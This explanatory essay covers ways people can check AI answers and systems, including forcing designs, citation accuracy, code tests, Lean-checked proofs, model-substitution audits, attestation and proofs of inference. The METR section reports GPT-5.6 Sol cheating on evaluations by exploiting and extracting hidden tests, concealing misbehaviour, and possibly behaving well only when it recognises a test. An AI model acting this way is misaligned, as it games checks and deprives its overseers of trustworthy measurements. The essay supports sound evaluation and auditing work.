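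Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but their evidence for this is mixed. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without it, and willingness to use the system frequently was 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it. Neither difference was significant. The researchers also found that people who trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. This would happen even if the designs had no effect on trust, because people who trust the AI more are more likely to follow its bad advice.

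The drop in approval was clearer among people who enjoy demanding thought. They gained the most from forcing, but with it their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and they were less willing to use the system. Other people gained less but liked the forcing designs about as much as immediate advice.

### Newer tests with language models

Some chatbots now show users a plan before carrying out a long task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested whether cognitive forcing helps people judge such plans. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts from GPT-4o for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind a plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

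Ghosh and colleagues conclude that identifying assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But its advantage was significant only over answering what-if questions, and no forcing design did significantly better than using none. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that answered them overrelied the most.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the main result. In it, people who identified assumptions had less than half the odds of a correct judgement that people without forcing had. This may be a coding mistake, because the analysis exactly reverses the raw order of the four groups and also reverses the finding that people did worse on tasks with planted errors. If the analysis actually predicted incorrect judgements, it would support identifying assumptions. As published, the study is weak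 evidence for or against doing so.

Gor and colleagues' quiz teams also had to answer before they saw the AI suggestions. Their accuracy rose from 42.8 per cent before seeing the suggestions to 81.7 per cent afterwards. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have given 77.6 per cent. No team saw the suggestions first, so the study can't show how much answering first contributed. Answering first may also have entrenched some mistakes. Teams with a wrong answer missed a correct AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time overall, but 64.5 per cent of the time when another AI agreed with their mistake.

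In other rounds, the teams had to decide whether to let an AI answer for them without knowing what it would say. They could mute it for the rest of the game, and eight of the nine teams scored more by muting it than they would have by leaving it on. But 73 per cent of the decisions to mute came later than was ideal. The players were experts and, unlike the woman with the painkiller, they learned at once whether the AI had been right.

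### Why vendors have little reason to adopt them

Some ways of reducing overreliance aren't worth adopting. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time, and a tiresome delay makes people reject one answer in ten regardless of quality. Out of 100 answers, they would avoid one wrong answer and lose nine right ones.

Vendors also have little incentive to adopt the designs that improve people's judgement. Users notice a 30-second wait every time, but seldom learn of the mistakes it prevents. If a company chose designs by asking users what they liked, it would reject Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges and prefer Ghosh and colleagues' what-if questions. Buçinca and colleagues expected users to resist forcing, and if only one company adopted it, its users could leave for a rival whose chatbot answered at once. The incentive should be stronger where the buyer pays for mistakes, as a hospital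 does when it chooses software for its doctors.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would annoy users less, but it requires a confidence score that discriminates between right and wrong answers. With chatbot B, a company could interrupt users only on the answers marked 62 per cent, which include 19 of its 20 mistakes. With chatbot A, whose marks are just as well calibrated, the company would have no basis for choosing when to interrupt.

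## Tools for checking an answer

A confidence score comes from the same system as the answer, so a user who relies on it is still trusting that system. She can instead compare the answer with outside evidence, such as a cited web page, the results of running a program, or a proof that a computer can check. These checks all take time or money, and many answers aren't worth the effort.

### When checking pays

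Leaving aside the harm that false alarms can do, a check pays if:

cost of the check < chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided

Suppose the woman with the painkiller could phone a pharmacist, which would take ten minutes of her time, worth $5 to her. Her chatbot is wrong about drug combinations one time in ten, the pharmacist would catch 95 per cent of its mistakes, and acting on a mistake would do her $1,000 of harm on average. The call would prevent 0.1 × 0.95 × $1,000 = $95 of harm on average, which is more than $5, so she should make it.

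Now suppose she asks who invented the bicycle, and the answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. A mistake might embarrass her at dinner, a harm we can value at $2. Looking it up would take two minutes of her time, worth $1, and catch 90 per cent of mistakes. The check would save her an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × $2 = 18 cents, which is less than $1, so it isn't worth making.

The chance that a check will find an error is easy to overlook. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" takes five seconds, but suppose this exposes only one mistake in 20. If the chatbot repeats its answer, the chance that the answer is wrong has fallen from 10 per cent to about 9.5, so she still needs to call the pharmacist.

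Under this rule, good confidence scores also save money. Chatbots A and B in the previous section each got 20 answers out of 100 wrong, but A gave every answer the same confidence score, while B gave low scores to 50 answers that included 19 of its mistakes. Suppose each mistake costs $10, and checking an answer costs $1 and catches 90 per cent of mistakes. A's user should check all 100 answers, spending $100 to save $180. B's user should check only the 50 low-scoring answers, spending $50 to save $171.

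Some people already behave roughly like this. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. One participant trusted ChatGPT's information "100%" when a mistake would be harmless, but only 70 to 80 per cent when the information had to be correct. This caution makes better sense as a rule about when to check than as calibrated trust, the paper's term for it, because ChatGPT doesn't become less accurate when more is at stake. Only 11 per cent of participants said they adjusted their trust to the situation.

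### Citations

A citation is a weak form of evidence, because the chatbot chooses it and the user still has to read the page. Researchers use two measures of how good a system's citations are:

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ all claims

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Suppose the chatbot's answer about the painkiller makes five claims. Four have one citation each, and the fifth has none. Three of the citations support their claims, but the fourth leads to a page about a different drug. Recall is three out of five, or 60 per cent, and precision is three out of four, or 75 per cent.

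Neither figure shows whether the three supported claims include the most important one, that the two drugs are safe together. A chatbot could also raise its precision by citing sources only for the claims that are easiest to support. Both measures compare the answer only with the cited page, so a chatbot that accurately repeats false information from that page gets a perfect score.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) applied these measures to four early search assistants, including Bing Chat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of the sentences, and 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more useful tended to have worse citations. Those products have since changed or disappeared, but *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem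 in newer search assistants and in research agents, which search the web for minutes at a time and then write a report. Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent across systems.

Few users would notice. When the Pew Research Center tracked Americans' browsing in March 2025, people who got an AI summary from Google clicked a link in it on only 1 per cent of visits. Ryser and colleagues cite one survey in which 66 per cent of employees said they relied on AI output without checking it, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified what AI told them. Skipping the check is sometimes sensible, since many searches are like the one about the bicycle. But more than half of the employees in the first survey reported making mistakes at work because of AI.

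Citations can raise trust even among people who don't open them. Ryser and colleagues report that people in earlier experiments tended to trust answers with references, even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Their trust typically fell once they checked the references and found them inaccurate. By Jacovi and Miller's test, the trust of people who never checked was unwarranted, because they would have trusted fake references just as much.

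A developer could make citations easier to check by having the assistant quote the exact sentence it relies on. Ordinary software could then easily catch invented quotations by checking whether the sentence appears on the cited page. The reader would still have to judge whether the sentence supports the claim and whether the page mentions an exception elsewhere.

### Tests of generated code

Someone who asks a model for a program can run it and see what it does, without trusting any source the model picked. Programmers do this with tests, each of which gives the program an input and compares its output with the correct one. A computer can run thousands of tests in the time it takes a person to read one web page.

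Suppose a model writes a leap-year function that returns true for every year divisible by four. The function passes tests on 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028, but it is wrong for 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years.

Passing a test shows that the program gives the right output for that input. To conclude anything about other inputs, we need to know how the testers chose their cases. If they drew 300 at random from the cases the program will handle in use, and it passed them all, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of such cases. A program that failed on exactly 1 per cent would pass all 300 only about one time in 20, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05.

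Even this guarantee covers only the kind of cases that the tests came from. The faulty leap-year rule is correct for every year from 1901 to 2099, so testing it on the birthdays of a shop's living customers would never reveal the mistake. The same function would fail in an archive of Victorian letters.

A model that writes both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in both. If a customer asks for a discount on orders "over $100" and the model wrongly includes orders of exactly $100, its tests will probably include them too. A model that can see the tests might write a program that only stores the expected outputs. Hiding some tests from the model guards against this, but not against faults that nobody thought to test for, such as a security hole.

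### Machine-checked proof

A mathematical proof covers every case of the claim it proves. But people make mistakes in proofs and reviewers miss them, so mathematicians have developed languages for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The best known is Lean. Its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

The author's reliability then doesn't matter, just as it didn't matter where the factors of 8,633 came from. A sound kernel will reject a proof that contains a false step, whether a professor, a language model or a random-number generator wrote it. The kernel is small compared with the proofs it checks, so experts can examine it closely or write independent checkers to compare with it.

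The reader still has to trust the statement of the theorem or read it for herself. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody had proved when Lean's developers began their work, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a model produces a Lean proof of it, but its definition of "prime" mistakenly covers all odd numbers. The theorem is now trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, because its kernel cannot check whether the definition matches the usual meaning of "prime".

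Reading a statement and its definitions is far less work than reading a proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published a document containing ten results by one of its models, each with a formal proof. It ran to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A mathematician who only wants to know whether the ten theorems are true can concentrate on their Lean statements. When such work has no formal proof, its correctness is "hard to establish without expert review", as OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged in February.

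### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released far more mathematics than experts could review quickly. It published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Only some of the manuscripts came with formal proofs, and published counts differ. *Mathspocalypse now* (The Week, 2026) quotes The Economist's figure of 127 papers, which is 18 per cent of the manuscripts but 34 per cent of the groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of results had a complete Lean proof four days after the release, which would be about 156 groups. The counts may use different definitions, or OpenAI may have added proofs in between, as it had promised.

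The rest depend on human readers, who found problems immediately. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

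The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2 per cent of the total, but this is a poor guide to how many are wrong, because hardly anyone had had time to read them. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. Asking another chatbot is no substitute for these checks, because the reader may be left with conflicting answers from two models. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled one of the most prominent results "a serious hallucination".

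The most thoroughly checked result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's manuscript claims the weaker result that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines long and takes its definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics, which leaves little room for a mistranslation. They also link to an outside replication of the check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had also worked through the proof by 19 October.

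A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis unintentionally provided a stronger check on OpenAI's claim about the zeta function. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof a day later. If every relevant zero has a real part of 1/2, then none has one above 7/8, so OpenAI's claim is true whether or not its own proof is correct. OpenAI's claims about a wider family of functions don't follow from Alpöge's theorem.

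To guard against faults in the checking software, the certifiers used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This is nearly right, but even perfect checkers would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The certifiers therefore confirmed separately that the theorem in the code was the one Riemann had in mind, as Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* describes.

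### When the proof and the paper differ

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of this that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead and asked it to write that argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the formal version might think the faulty argument was sound.

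Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known result, a September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one point the paper states a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest statement in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

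How much this mismatch matters depends on what the reader needs. An engineer who needs only the theorem can rely on the code. A mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative bound in her own work has no machine-checked guarantee that it is correct. The mismatch also makes it harder to judge the manuscripts that have no formal proof. Even if every attempt to formalise the others had succeeded, the translation might have corrected mistakes, so the success wouldn't show that the model's written proofs are usually right.

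Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. That result concerns a method that would work for every possible text. People can still compare one paper with one piece of code, just as programmers can show that a particular program finishes despite the halting problem. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, proposes making such comparisons easier by matching each step of a detailed written proof with a named part of the formal one, though it concedes that matching their structure can't establish that the two proofs mean the same thing.

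Formal checking is becoming much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks in May 2026 was full of errors. By September, Anthropic's agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, to experts' satisfaction, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalising a theorem whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. All the errors were minor, but human reviewers had let them through.

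### Whether proof produces trust

In *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, Salehi Fathabadi (2026) argues that proving an AI system correct will not by itself make people trust it. In her example, doctors distrust a diagnostic system verified for accuracy and fairness, because they can't see how it reaches its diagnoses. Hospital administrators hesitate because nobody knows who would be liable for a mistake. She uses the term "certification theatre" for systems that meet formal requirements without addressing what the people affected by them care about.

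The paper reports no experiment, and the Riemann proof is a counterexample to its general claim. The Lean and Mathlib organisations declared "full confidence" in 17 million lines that nobody could have read in a day. Their trust was warranted because the checkers would have rejected a proof with a false step. But they knew what the checkers do and had examined the theorem's statement themselves, while most other people have to trust the experts.

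The argument is stronger on what verification leaves out. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the 722 manuscripts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Others objected that OpenAI had not published the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. A formal proof addresses neither complaint, because it supports trust only in the theorem. Similarly, the woman with the painkiller would gain little from a proof that her chatbot's software never crashes.

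Salehi Fathabadi wants formal methods to cover these concerns too. One requirement she proposes is, roughly, that whenever a user gets new evidence about a system, the user's trust eventually adapts appropriately. In standard temporal logic, "eventually" sets no deadline, so a driver could trust a faulty car for ten years before adapting and still meet the requirement. A proof would also apply only to a mathematical model of the driver. Another requirement is that every decision come with a "comprehensible" explanation, and somebody would have to define that word formally. Experts accept Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, but no such definition exists for what a patient can understand.

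### Questions without a cheap check

Most of what people ask chatbots has no formal statement to prove and no test to run. The effort needed to check an answer can also differ greatly between similar requests. One participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey had ChatGPT shorten texts they had written themselves, and could see at once whether the result was good. Another had used it to summarise many texts and was alarmed to learn during the survey that it makes things up. That participant could check each sentence of a summary against the original, but would have to read the original in full to find out what the summary had left out, and a summary is supposed to save that work.

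A translation into a language the user can't read presents the same difficulty. A doctor can check an answer about an odd set of symptoms, and a lawyer can check one about an unusual clause in an employment contract, but an appointment with either may cost hundreds of dollars. The woman with the painkiller can ask a pharmacist for free.

Advice about the future is even harder to check. Someone who asks whether to fix her mortgage rate for five years will have to wait five years to see the result, and even good advice may turn out badly. No expert can confirm whether she should forgive her brother or leave a job she finds dull. When she can't check the answer, she can sometimes limit the harm from a mistake, for example by renting in a new city for a month before she sells her house.

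## Tools for checking a system and its operator

A user who can't check an answer can look for evidence about the system that produced it. Suppose the company behind the painkiller chatbot advertises that the chatbot was found safe for questions about drugs by an outside laboratory. This helps the woman only if the laboratory did test it, the test measured how it handles questions like hers, and the model answering her tonight is the one the laboratory tested. If the company also promises to keep her medical questions private, she needs evidence for that too.

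If she were 90 per cent sure of each of these four things, and they were independent, she should be only about 66 per cent sure that all four hold (0.9⁴).

### What a clean record shows

Programmers who run 300 random tests without a failure can be fairly confident that their program fails less than 1 per cent of the time. The same reasoning works for any number of tests. If a system fails in a share p of uses, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

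p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the system could still fail up to 10,000 times in a million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in a million, the laboratory would need about three million clean tests. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 1.6 per cent for 300 tests.

Laboratories can easily overstate n, the number of tests. If they ask 30 questions in ten wordings each, they may learn little more than they would from 30 tests, which leave an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the failure rate. If they notice only half of the failures, 300 tests count as only 150, and the limit doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. A company can also mislead by choosing which results to advertise. If it tests 20 versions of a model that each fail 1 per cent of the time, about one of them will pass all 300 tests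 by luck.

The rule also holds only if the tests are a fair sample of what users ask. Suppose 2 per cent of users ask about medicines for children and the tests contain no such questions. The tests give no upper limit for the failure rate among those users, so the overall failure rate could be nearly 3 per cent even after 300 tests without a failure.

### A test that depended on how cheating was scored

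METR (2026) had trouble deciding what counted as a failure when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives models software tasks and estimates their "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to expose information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

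| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it avoided. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

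METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own figures, which an outside evaluation is supposed to make unnecessary.

METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, since monitoring that catches these would probably catch something worse. This is some evidence that the monitoring works, but the detected incidents don't show how many OpenAI missed. METR might worry *more* if future models appeared to misbehave less, because they might have learned to hide it. GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned about the evaluation environment. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, the rule of 3 ÷ n doesn't apply, because the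 tests no longer resemble ordinary use. METR thinks that ruling this out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which evaluators don't normally get before a release.

### Statistical tests of which model is answering

Even a good test of a model doesn't help users who are given a different one. Many people reach models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and the company running it may save money by substituting a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes checks on 24 endpoints (addresses that accept requests) run by "shadow APIs", services that unofficially resell access to models. Eleven failed an identity check, and three more deviated substantially from the official models. Some endpoints advertised as GPT-5 gave replies resembling those of GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3, which other companies make.

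Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect such differences from replies alone:

1. Send the same 20 to 25 prompts, about ten times each, to the suspect API and to a copy of the model known to be genuine.
2. Compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of one).
3. Calculate the difference between the two sets of replies, using the formula below.
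4. Shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate. If the real difference is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the API is probably not serving the genuine model in its original form.

difference = similarity among genuine replies + similarity among suspect replies − 2 × similarity between the two sets

For example, suppose two genuine replies match at 20 positions on average, and so do two suspect replies, but a genuine reply and a suspect one match at only 14. The difference is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. If both sets of replies came from the same model, all three averages would be about 20 and the difference would be close to zero.

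In simulations, the test detected altered models 77.4 per cent of the time (the median across several kinds of alteration). Gao and colleagues then tried it on commercial APIs in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven of the 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models differed from the version Meta had published. Some providers may have stored the model's weights less precisely to save money, and others may have got a setting wrong, so the differences don't prove that the providers were dishonest.

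A provider can make model substitution harder to detect by doing it only some of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that this kind of test did no better than chance at a substitution rate of 20 per cent. It also found that honest providers can appear to serve different models only because they run different software.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses both problems. An auditor who has the genuine model's weights can calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it:

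z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

Honest providers choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Different settings tend to shift the scores of all replies together, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that stand out. The auditor finds the temperature at which the scores balance around zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. The provider fails the check if there are more of these than honest settings would normally produce.

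An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges, and honest providers failed it no more than 6.9 per cent of the time. When a provider substituted a tenth of its replies, the audit detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings. Two earlier tests never did so in the settings where the paper compared them, after the researchers adjusted them to tolerate honest differences between providers.

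However, *API-TAIL*'s method also failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the model's previous release, which is the same size. A dishonest provider would gain little from this swap, because models of the same size cost about the same to run. But a user could still suffer if the old release made mistakes that the new one had corrected.

The auditor can't use this method on a commercial model whose weights are secret. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) check whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises, using only a trusted source of the genuine model's replies. They repeatedly ask the model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the pattern of choices can identify the model. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.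 But a reseller could recognise these questions and send only those to the genuine model. An honest reseller can also fail the audit because of a harmless change of settings.

These comparisons don't help when the suspect is the developer itself, since its API is usually the only source of the genuine model. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an API's current replies with its earlier ones. If someone had saved the painkiller chatbot's replies from last spring, they could tell that its operator had since replaced the model, but not whether the new one is worse at drug questions.

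### Hardware attestation

Attestation is a signed statement from a computer's hardware about which software the computer is running. It can provide some evidence of whether a chatbot's operator keeps a promise of privacy, which testing the chatbot's replies can't show.

Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design, which works roughly like this:

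1. Apple inspects each server and certifies the secret keys held in its security chip.
2. The server can run only software that Apple has signed. It produces a *measurement* of that software, a short code that would change if anyone altered the software.
3. Apple publishes the measurements in a public log. It can add entries but can't remove any without others being able to detect it.
4. Before sending a request, the user's phone checks the server's certificate and looks for its measurement in the log. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing. Otherwise it encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it.

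If an Apple engineer secretly changed the software to save users' conversations, the measurement would change and phones would not connect. Apple could add the altered software to the log, but outsiders could then discover the change.

Researchers might discover a fault late, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish software after logging it. During that time, phones can send data to software that nobody outside Apple has examined. Once researchers have the software, they still have to find the fault. Apple gives them tools for this, and AppleInsider reports that Apple has also published the source code of some key components and offers rewards starting at $50,000. The log therefore does more to deter Apple from breaking its promise than to prevent Apple from breaking it.

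Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, so users must trust Apple not to certify a server that misreports its software. Apple has made this kind of cheating harder. An outside observer monitors part of the hardware inspection, and another company's relay hides users' internet addresses, so it would be difficult to direct one person's requests to a doctored server. Still, attestation protects users better against a hacker or a rogue employee than against Apple as a whole.

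The design also makes the servers harder to run. Engineers normally diagnose a faulty server by logging in remotely and reading detailed logs, but Apple removed both options because either could expose users' data. Other operators would have to give up similar tools before attestation could support the same promise.

Attestation can also help show which model is answering, because an operator can have the hardware measure the model's weights. If a laboratory published the measurement of the model it tested, a user's device could check that the server was running that model.

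### Proofs of inference

Attestation requires trust in whoever makes and certifies the hardware. A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't, because anyone can check it by calculation. (Inference means running a trained model to produce a reply.)

These proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Suppose an operator claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives C:

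| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C (claimed) | 19, 22 | 43, 51 |

The last number should be 50. A checker can find that C is wrong without redoing the multiplication. She picks a random list of numbers, r, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If r is (1, 1), then B × r is (11, 15) and A × (B × r) is (41, 93). But C × r is (41, 94), so the claim is false. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes 125 billion steps, while this check takes 75 million.

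If r had been (1, 0), the check would have missed the error, because the zero cancels the column that contains it. The operator must therefore commit to C before learning r, and the checker must choose r from a very large range of numbers, so that a false claim has almost no chance of passing.

Proof systems extend this idea so that the checker doesn't need the matrices either. The operator first publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint of the model's weights that it can't later match to different weights. With each reply, the operator sends a proof that the committed weights produce that reply to the user's prompt. A *zero-knowledge* proof does this without revealing the weights.

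Until recently this was far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that an earlier system would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, so it may be too high, but newer systems are clearly much faster. Anthropic and its collaborators released one, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Another is Sable, from Solberg's *Sable* (2026). The figures for FlashProve are mostly from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

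| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B (about 32 billion each) |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Computing needed, compared with an ordinary reply | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
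| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two computing figures aren't strictly comparable, because Solberg measured Sable against his own software and Anthropic measured FlashProve against a widely used serving program. A Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents, which is cheap for a question about drug interactions but expensive for a company that answers millions of questions about bicycles.

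The operator could instead prove only a random sample of replies. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that an operator can send a reply first and prove it later if an auditor asks. If an auditor picked 300 replies at random from a million and the operator proved them all, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident, by the 3 ÷ n rule, that the operator had substituted another model in less than 1 per cent of the million. If each proof took 50 times as much computing as the reply itself, the 300 proofs would add only 1.5 per cent to the operator's computing. The operator must not know in advance which replies the auditor will choose.

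Another way to save money is to prove less about each reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that reveals only a sampled path through the network's calculations. The method commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas an earlier system took 388 seconds to prove a reply from the same model. But an operator that cheated outside the sampled path could pass any single check, so the method depends on repeated checks.

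### What a proof of inference leaves out

FlashProve and Sable both prove replies from a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary models use decimals, which computers round during the calculation, so the result can depend on the hardware and the order of the additions. An operator who wants to prove its replies must therefore serve the whole-number version, which may be worse. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token 86.3 per cent of the time. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, the whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals. Because the versions can differ, a laboratory should test the one that users will get.

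Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to prove replies from models served in the ordinary way, with decimals and random sampling. This would solve the problem, but Song is an independent researcher and demonstrated the method mostly on small models. One proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

The proofs may also cover less of a reply than users expect. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only the one token after a stretch of text. It can check every token of a stored reply, but only to a looser standard. It would also accept a reply the operator had cut short. Sable covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop. Solberg is describing a competitor, but Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) also reports that FlashProve doesn't cover random sampling, which most chatbots use.

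The software could also have faults. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to show that FlashProve's protocol is sound. But according to Help Net Security, the team doesn't guarantee that the published paper, the Lean version and the fast program people would run all match.

A valid proof shows only that the reply came from the weights the operator committed to. Gong and colleagues show that those weights can be a small model disguised as a large one, so the commitment is of little use unless someone trustworthy has examined the model. Even then, the proof doesn't show that the model behaves well, and it would still be valid if the model recommended a dangerous combination of drugs.

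Proofs are most useful when combined with outside tests. According to Infobae, one use Anthropic proposes is letting evaluators confirm that the public gets the model they tested. Developers would have to publish a fingerprint of every model they release. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to use the system. Apple's attestation, by contrast, already protects a commercial service.

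### The terms of an audit

Even with these tools, people still have to examine a model and decide whether it is safe. How much users can rely on these examiners depends on what the examiners are allowed to see, who chooses and pays them, and whether they can publish unfavorable findings.

METR had good access for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided both the final model and a version without its usual guardrails, along with the raw chain of thought, which ordinary customers can't see. OpenAI also answered questions about its safety practices and told METR about incidents inside the company.

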